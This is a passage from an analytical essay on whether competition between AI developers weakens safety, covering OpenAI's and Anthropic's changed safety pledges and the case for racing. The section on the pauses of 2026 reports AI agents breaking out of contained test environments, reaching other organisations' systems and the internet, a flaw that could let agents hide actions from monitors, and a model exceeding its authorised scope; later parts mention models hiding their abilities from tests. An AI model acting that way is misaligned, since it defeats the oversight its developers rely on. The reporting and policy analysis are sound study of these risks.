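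The case does weaken the common argument that a company's own interest in avoiding accidents will keep it careful. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid this. Either its managers badly underestimated the risk, or the people under pressure to meet the schedule were not thinking about the company's long-term losses.

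### When competition saved lives

Competition can also make people safer. The clearest example comes from English hospitals, because the rules of their competition changed.

In the 1990s, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service competed for contracts from buyers who could bargain over price but had little information about the quality of care. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that death rates after heart attacks were higher where hospitals faced more competition. These hospitals shortened their waiting times, which buyers could see, but apparently let less visible parts of their care get worse.

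From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital, and the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals had more competitors nearby, with no increase in spending. Critics of this research object that ambulance crews, not patients, decide where most heart attack victims go. Its defenders treat heart attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run in general.

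If both findings are right, competition made hospitals better at whatever won them business, and safety improved once they no longer competed on price and patients could compare quality. Neither period was a race to finish first, so the example doesn't refute the claim about first-mover incentives. But it is evidence against any general rule that more rivals mean less safety, and it fits the earlier point that customers don't reward precautions they can't see.

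### How well each study isolates the effect of competition

The table ranks the evidence, strongest first, by how confidently we can say that competition caused the difference in behaviour. It leaves out the language model results, which are not evidence about people, and the patent race experiments, which measured spending.

| Evidence | What differed | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein's survey experiment | Whether scientists believed they had a rival, at random | What they said they would do |
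| Contest experiments | Prizes, odds or position, under controlled rules | Gambles with money |
| Hill and Stein's protein data | How much scientists cared about coming first, not at random | Quality of real work |
| English hospitals | Number of nearby rivals, before and after a change in the rules | Death rates |
| Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race | Size of the danger, with competition held constant | Safe and Unsafe moves |
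| Boeing 737 MAX | Nothing, as it is a single case | Documents, testimony and two crashes |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Nothing that the organisers controlled | The organisers' impressions |

The AI race experiment ranks fifth even though it is the only controlled experiment here about AI. Running the same game again with some participants playing alone for a fixed reward could move it to the top. The survey and the protein data support the claim that competition makes people less careful better together than either does alone. The survey isolates the effect of competition but records only intentions, while the protein data show what scientists did, though other causes could explain the pattern. Both point to a real effect, modest in the survey and larger in the protein data, among people whose mistakes others could later correct.

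## What AI companies have done under pressure from rivals

Protein researchers and aircraft makers work under different conditions from AI developers, so the incentive claim also has to fit what AI companies have done. The questions in each case are whether the company cut a precaution, whether a rival's progress was one of its reasons, and whether it would have kept the precaution if no rival had been close. The best evidence of what a company would have done without rivals is usually its own account, though executives may have motives for blaming competitors.

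### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. One of the newspaper's sources said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

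Testing against a fixed deadline is a weaker precaution even if the testers finish every test, because they have no time to follow up a worrying result. So OpenAI probably did cut a corner. The evidence that rivals were the reason is weaker. OpenAI had lost first place on Epoch AI's index to Anthropic about three months earlier, and the launch date looks like an attempt to get ahead of Google. But the Post's account is mainly about a deadline, and a company with no rivals can also set a bad deadline.

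In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Citing eight people familiar with the tests, it said the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI came under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge.

The drop from six months to days probably exaggerates the change, though. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while many later ones were smaller steps from a model that OpenAI had already tested. OpenAI had also automated more of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, which mentions similar reports of shortened reviews, describes a process that combines automated tests with in-depth reviews. Automated tests can save time without making the process less thorough. The in-depth reviews are more worrying, because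 OpenAI's policy requires them only if its internal safety advisers want more evidence, and a company in a hurry has a reason to avoid asking for it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card and published one about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. If it had, the delay mostly hurt outsiders, who couldn't check the tests while people were already using the model. Google had little to gain on its rivals by delaying the card, because writing one doesn't hold up the next training run. More likely, Google had sped up its releases and was not writing reports as quickly. Rivalry may explain the faster releases, but it would then be at most an indirect cause of the late card.

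### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI also linked its safeguards to its rivals in writing. Its *Preparedness Framework* lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

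A section on marginal risk covers the case where a rival develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, uses the wording "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

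OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unguarded system would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This is a good argument about misuse, because somebody who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model refuses least, so strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm once an equally capable model is available without them. The argument is much weaker for harm that a model causes by itself. A rival's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer, so loosening OpenAI's controls too would add a second source of danger. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from doing that, but OpenAI decides whether the condition holds.

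The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival. If the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this. In 2018, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to artificial general intelligence.

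Rivals can affect the result in a less obvious way too, because OpenAI's advisers also consider the existing risk from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework's conditions about marginal risk aren't attached to this step, although OpenAI promises to publish any context that was decisive in a decision to release a model.

OpenAI weakened a promise by adding the clause, and named rivals as the reason, but the addition did not itself weaken any safeguard. If OpenAI keeps its word, it will say publicly when it uses the clause. The clause is still relevant because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under European law, leaves the older framework in use.

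OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to competition for another change in the same update. Fortune reported that the company had made tests for whether a model could spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI said that persuasion calls for solutions across society and doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. That is a debatable claim about what the framework is for, but a company with no rivals could make it too.

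### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The clearest case is Anthropic, which published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund quote an earlier description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment.

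Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

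Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the same reason. Futurism quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Rivals were only one of the reasons Anthropic gave for weakening its promise. Another was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that stronger models are released before the results are in. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. One security standard, designed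 to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to the research organisation RAND, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition probably contributed to Anthropic's decision not to keep the pledge, although it's hard to say how much. A company without rivals would have faced equally ambiguous tests and a security standard just as hard to meet, but it could have waited until somebody worked out how to meet that standard. Waiting would still have reduced its revenue and frustrated investors. It would not have given another company the lead, which is the consequence that Anthropic emphasises.

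Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise in advance because of what it expected rivals to do, which is how care can break down in an assurance game.

### How much the old pledge was worth

Williams and Freund point out that the pledge had always contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic in effect starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind, whereas before it started from strong future safeguards and could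 lower them if rivals were careless.

Many people thought the old pledge was firmer than that. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, concedes that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. One reader commented on the post that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he would rather it say so openly than break them silently.

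Williams and Freund also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting how capable its models were, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If they are right, the change reduced safety less than its wording suggests. But it also removed the embarrassment Anthropic would have faced for releasing a model without adequate safeguards, so they expect such releases to become more likely.

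Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports that it built the filters on its own, at reasonable cost, while its rivals were close behind. That fits the earlier point that competition mainly threatens costly precautions.

### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

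An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic would still hold back. Its first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly in the lead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until its lead is no longer significant |
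| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if it has to |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

This comes close to directly answering what a company would do without rivals. Anthropic promises to delay if it is well ahead or if everybody else is careful. It makes no such promise for when a close rival is careless, which is the situation the incentive claim is about. In the mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise takes more precautions the larger its lead. Still, Anthropic is stating what it intends to do, much like the structural biologists who imagined having a rival.

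The promises may also rarely apply. When a new model takes the lead every seven weeks or so, a company will seldom have clear evidence that no rival is about to catch up. It would also need strong evidence about the safety measures of every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without that evidence, the promise to delay doesn't apply.

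Anthropic has since softened this a little. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which is a weaker commitment than promising to pause. Anthropic had first made this commitment in April, and called the changes mostly clarifications.

Anthropic's new policy could give researchers better evidence than they have now, by creating a dated record of a company citing its rivals as a reason to proceed. The policy requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how it compares with those rivals and how the comparison affected its assessment. When this argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must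 approve the report.

Companies also copy one another's precautions. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first safety policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and worry that these companies will now use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The pauses of 2026

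If a close rival always outweighed safety, no company would have stopped training in 2026. Several did.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that this was 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and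 it fixed the flaws they found.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had got into real organisations' systems during tests. At the end of August it announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

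The companies made these decisions mostly because of bad news about their own models. In the earlier formula, an incident raises a developer's estimate of the added risk (Δr), and perhaps also of how much a disaster would hurt it (X), since it now has regulators, customers and victims to answer to. A shortcut that looked profitable before the incident may not look profitable afterward, even if rivals are just as close. The pauses are therefore consistent with the incentive claim, but they contradict the stronger claim that a developer in a race can't stop on its own.

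The pauses were also short. Eleven days is less than a quarter of a typical seven-week lead, and OpenAI's two pauses together come to about half. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, during OpenAI's second pause, and by the end of the month the model led Artificial Analysis's ranking of AI models. But Anthropic must have trained it before the pause began, so the pause can't explain why OpenAI was behind then. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could set OpenAI back more, depending on how long it takes to release something better.

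So companies have accepted a few weeks' delay after an incident they could not ignore, but nobody has yet seen one accept six months with a rival close behind. Rivalry may also have shortened the pauses. On October 22, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A company in no hurry might have waited for somebody else to check the fixes before it resumed training.

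The public calls for restraint, such as the July staff statement, went further than the pauses but committed the companies to less. In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. We would expect this from the models, because a company can let in evaluators without losing much ground to its rivals, even if none of them does the same.

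### Haste or plain error

The incidents behind these pauses do not by themselves show that developers cut corners. AI agents under test got out of environments that were supposed to contain them, and some reached other organisations' systems. Companies blamed configuration errors for several of these escapes, so the immediate cause was often a mistake of a kind that organisations with no competitors also make.

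But hurried people make more mistakes and check their work less. When OpenAI finally set its agents to look for ways out, they took less than two weeks to find weaknesses that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI could have run this search earlier with very little delay to its other work. That criticism is reasonable, though easier to make in hindsight, since some of the flaws were previously unknown. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Its developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. OpenAI also reported that its search found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors, so some precautions were working.

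The errors show that OpenAI's containment was weaker than it should have been. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have looked sooner if no rival had been close. The errors would support the claim that competition gives developers an incentive to cut safety corners only if there were also evidence of a connection, such as managers postponing a planned security review because a competitor was about to launch.

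### How the companies compare

The newest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded nine companies in July. The highest overall grade was C+. Among the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and one rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall, and that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. On plans for existential safety, meaning the control of AI that could threaten humanity, the best grade was D+ and six companies failed.

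The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute describes the same four companies as leaders in safety practice. Counting broken pledges would make the most careless companies look the best, because a company that never promised to pause has no promise to break.

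The grades are weak evidence of why companies behave as they do. All nine companies are in the same competition, yet their grades range from C+ to F, so management and national rules must also matter a lot. A grade may fall because a company's conduct changed, because the reviewers became stricter, or because its models became more dangerous while its safeguards stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute also has a view of its own, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index was released that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The reviewers' findings about the pledges are still easy to check, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the policies are public.

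### How far the record supports a causal claim

The evidence supports the claim that pressure from rivals has weakened some companies' safety promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite rivals in their policies as a reason to do less than they otherwise might, and Anthropic describes when it would do more. There is much less evidence that this pressure has weakened the precautions themselves. Most of it comes from anonymous accounts of shortened tests at one company, and it's hard to tell how much of the shortening was due to competition rather than ordinary deadlines or better testing tools.

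Companies' statements may overstate or understate how much rivals influenced their decisions. Blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that a precaution was too expensive, and it can help a company argue for regulation that also binds its rivals. But a company that shortened a test because of a rival's launch would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The cases that become public are also unrepresentative, because they depend on who talked to a reporter and which models misbehaved. A precaution that a company kept despite a close rival rarely makes the news.

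The deeper difficulty is that competitive pressure, the supposed cause, has hardly varied. Since early 2024, every leading developer has had a close rival nearly all the time. OpenAI had a long lead with GPT-4, which it had tested for six months, and its testing times fell after it lost that lead. That fits the claim that competition gives developers an incentive to cut safety work, but OpenAI also became a much larger business in those years, with a different product and different methods.

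A better test would compare launches within one company. For each launch, the company has records of the planned date, the planned tests and what rivals announced in the meantime. If it cut tests more often just after a rival announced a model, and its own models were otherwise similar, ordinary deadlines would not easily explain the difference. Outside evaluators working at the company could make this comparison without publishing anything about how the models work.

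## The argument that a careful developer should race

Some people accept that competition makes developers less careful and still think that a careful developer should compete and try to win. Their argument has five steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a lasting influence on what happens next.
3. We are more careful than our rivals.
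4. If we are ahead, we can spend some of our lead on safety.
5. So we should try to be first.

The company best known for this reasoning is Anthropic, founded in 2021 by Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that AI could start to transform the world within about a decade, though it conceded that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong. A text attributed to Anthropic, which the internet user kouteiheika quoted in December 2025, describes the company's strategy as a "calculated bet". According to the text, if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

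Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument for the United States in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He meant that the country could "cash in" part of its lead to do more safety work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei proposed a similar "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). As Katzke and Futerman describe it, a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei hopes could lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

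The third step means something different when the racer is a country. Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry about what an authoritarian state would do with powerful AI, but a country can be more democratic than its rival without being more careful. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. So even excellent evidence that Anthropic is careful would do little to support an American race against China.

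### Whether somebody else would build it anyway

Even if somebody is certain to build powerful AI, the timing matters. *Against racing to AGI* describes a case in which racing doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models is then replaced twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before they face a more dangerous one. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI doesn't speed them up much.

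One reply is that slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Researchers need advanced models to study, because a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one, and advanced models can also do some of the research. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to strong models, but their employer doesn't need to have the strongest. A company a few months behind could study nearly the same systems. Amodei himself once said Anthropic aimed to do safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead of other companies.

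When countries race, the leader's actions may affect whether a rival builds the technology. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a "US National Project", in which the American government takes control of domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence. They think this would alarm other countries and could push China to join the race or sabotage the project. A country can also keep racing after its rival is defeated. Barnett and Scher note that the United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The project continued after Germany surrendered.

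The first builder is also less likely to have lasting influence than it may seem. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead a country is, rather than on reaching a particular level of AI. If we number the levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can also steal the leader's technology. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can stop the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states.

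### Several developers can't all be the most careful

If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five have the same reason to speed up.

In a field of five developers, four could truthfully make the weaker claim that they are more careful than the least careful one. If that claim were enough to justify racing, nearly every developer would be justified in racing.

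Developers are also badly placed to judge whether they are more careful than their rivals. They know their own internal precautions but learn about a rival's mostly from published reports and embarrassing leaks. They also know the reasons for their own shortcuts but not for a rival's. People also disagree about what being careful involves. For example, kouteiheika quoted Anthropic's text to mock it, arguing that a company that helps the American military has no right to talk about safety.

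Adding developers can increase the danger even if all of them are equally careful. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome because only one has to go ahead. Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 41 percent. If a sixth, equally careful developer joins, the chance rises to 47 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because developers look at much of the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes.

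The argument also requires the developer to stay more careful than its rivals until the end of the race, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. A developer that enters because of its high standards may have lowered them by then. Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause, partly because of its rivals.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer six months ahead can pause for up to six months without losing first place. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, and one or two months would be much worse. The typical lead between companies since early 2024 has been about seven weeks.

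Aschenbrenner could reply that AI will be doing much of the safety research by then. If AI made this research ten times faster, work that now takes about 16 months would take seven weeks. But AI would presumably speed up capability research as well, so there would be more to make safe. A lot then depends on how much of the AI's work goes to safety, and a close race gives developers a reason to use it for capabilities instead.

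OpenAI once had a plan of this kind. It wanted to build an automated researcher that would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its developers intend, and it promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that the company had not kept its promise. The best evidence that a company would use its lead to improve safety is GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months before releasing it, while far ahead of its competitors. But this is only one case, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

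A leader also has to know how large its lead is. Barnett and Scher give several reasons why this is hard across national borders. A rival can make its models do badly on tests or hide their abilities behind a password, and nobody knows how to determine the most a model can do. A leader that isn't sure it is six months ahead will be reluctant to spend three months on safety. And if it wanted the lead because it feared its rival, that fear is also a reason to keep it.

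Katzke and Futerman see a worse problem for countries. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, a rival that saw the United States pulling ahead would have a reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. They can think of three ways to avoid this:

- The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
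- The United States keeps the project secret. This is unlikely to work, because such a project would need enormous amounts of electricity and equipment.
- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. But this requires a close race, which leaves no lead to spend on safety.

If this argument is right, a large lead is itself dangerous, but the argument depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Unfortunately, that is also when Aschenbrenner wants the United States to slow down and use up its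 lead.

### When joining the race makes it more dangerous

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a country might persuade itself to build superintelligence. The country thinks that if it builds the system, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it chooses to build because it thinks the risk is lower.

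The conclusion depends on treating defeat as being as bad as the end of humanity. If Chinese dominance accounts for half of the 20 percent, the chance of losing control is 10 percent whether or not the developer builds. Someone who cared only about human survival would then have no reason to prefer building.

The example also assumes that the country would win and that its decision wouldn't affect how carefully anyone else worked. We can relax both assumptions by looking at a careful developer deciding whether to enter a race. Suppose that if it stays out, a rival wins and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If it joins, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10 percent.

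If the rivals carry on as before, joining lowers the overall risk to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20, or 16 percent. But if the new competitor makes them hurry and their risk rises to 30 percent, the overall risk is 22 percent and the careful developer has made things worse. Joining breaks even if the rivals' risk rises to about 26.7 percent.

More generally, if the careful developer wins with probability p, joining lowers the risk only when

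rise in the rivals' risk < p ÷ (1 − p) × (rivals' original risk − careful developer's risk)

With the same risks of 20 and 10 percent, the break-even points are as follows.

| Chance that the careful developer wins | Rise in rivals' risk at which joining starts to do harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 40% | 6.7 percentage points |
| 60% | 15 percentage points |

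A developer with a one-in-five chance of winning therefore does harm if its presence raises the rivals' risk from 20 percent to more than 22.5 percent. A stronger developer can raise its rivals' risk by more before it does harm, but it probably also frightens them more. The calculation also has to use the careful developer's risk while racing. If haste raised that risk from 10 to 15 percent, the figure in the third row would fall from 6.7 points to 3.3.

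Nobody knows the real values. In Gan's model, a third lab makes the other two race much harder. In practice, one company's product clearly can speed up another company. Amodei has defended Anthropic by saying it didn't cause the acceleration that followed ChatGPT, and that Google's reaction might have been ten times more important than anything else. That is a fair defence of what Anthropic did at the time, but it also illustrates how strongly a single competitor can respond to a launch. It is much harder to say how much Anthropic has sped up the others since then, because OpenAI and Google would have been competing anyway.

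### The race to the top

A careful developer could also make its rivals safer. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and copy one another's good practices. In the example above, a developer with a 20 percent chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 20 to 18 percent if its rivals don't change. If they copy enough of its precautions to lower their risk to 18 percent, the overall risk falls to 16.4 percent. If rivals copied enough, entering could be worthwhile even for a developer with no chance of winning.

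There is some evidence that a careful developer's safety practices influence its competitors. Many other companies have published safety policies like Anthropic's, though Anthropic can't take all the credit, because governments were asking for the same thing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is a clearer case of one company responding to another.

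These are promises, however, and companies can copy weaker promises as easily as stronger ones. Four leading companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Nobody has shown that one company's retreat caused the others, but nobody has shown that the original policies spread through copying either.

Safety research may spread more easily than restraint. Anthropic says it has focused on steadily publishing safety research that should be useful to other developers. Rendall and colleagues argue that countries also have a reason to share such work, because none benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices made accidents less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful. This example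 suggests that rivals may share precautions that protect everybody and require little sacrifice, but it is little evidence that a rival would copy a decision to wait six months.

Being near the frontier probably does help a company show that a precaution works, because it can do so in a product that people pay for and not just in an experiment, as a university could. Anthropic did this with its filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, but it could have done so from second or third place.

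### What a country would win

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if a careful country wins the race, the assumptions that make victory valuable also make it dangerous. For superintelligence to give one country a decisive military advantage, AI would have to improve very quickly, since otherwise other countries would keep up. But AI is hardest to control when it improves that quickly, because methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working and there is little time to invent new ones. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be terrible.

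The argument is strong against anyone who wants to race for military dominance. It is weaker against someone who expects only a modest advantage from winning, which doesn't require such rapid improvement. But a modest advantage is also less of a reason to race.

Winning could also threaten the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The few people in control of the system, in a company or the security services, would have the same advantage over other citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think that this would make a coup much easier, and that a race increases the risk because the project would have to be fast and secret.

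Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, list seven ways a US National Project could fail:

- China overtakes it.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- It leads to war.
- The technology stops improving.
- The AI pursues the wrong goals.
- The AI works but gives no decisive advantage.
- Somebody uses it to seize power.

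If the project had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each of these failures, it would avoid all seven only 48 percent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the failures overlap and one of them, the technology ceasing to improve, would hardly be a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high both for the national project and for today's lightly regulated competition. They think the project would do better at preventing misuse than today's competition does, but worse at avoiding war. These ratings are their own judgements, not the output of a model.

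### If the careful developer stays out

The best reply to the case against racing is that a careful developer that drops out alone may leave the frontier to the least careful developers. The papers that argue against racing mostly compare it with international cooperation, which a company can't bring about alone. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race, though it calls such certainty implausible and argues that a country can influence its rival's choice.

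*Against racing to AGI* starts with a table in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. After describing the dangers, it lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, so racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. To change that, racing alone has to look worse than mutual restraint, and the disagreement is over whether it does.

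Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice between racing and holding back with made-up payoffs. A country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This low threshold illustrates why Katzke and Futerman believe that imperfect inspections could be enough for an agreement. Aschenbrenner would reject the payoff of 2 for racing alone, because he thinks an American victory could go well.

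Instead of dropping out or trying to be first, a company can stay close enough to the frontier to do useful safety research and influence its rivals, without releasing the model that makes them all hurry. It can also protect its lead by securing its models against theft, which doesn't require moving faster. Barnett and Scher point out that better security and export controls on chips would help the United States stay ahead and make a later halt easier to enforce, although export controls may antagonise China and encourage it to make its own chips.

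A company that tries to lead for the sake of safety could say in advance how large a lead it would give up and how it would use the time. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead, but it hasn't said how many months ahead it would have to be. Without a number, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company is racing for safety or for money.

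## Whether "race" describes AI development accurately

The argument for joining the race takes for granted that there is one. A literal race has five features:

- a finish line that all the competitors recognise
- competitors who are all trying to reach it
- a single winner
- a prize that the winner keeps
- a result that depends on speed.

The space race had most of the features of a race. Landing people on the Moon was a clear goal, and once the United States had done it, no other country could be first. AI development has only some of these features, and they differ between companies and governments.

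### The companies

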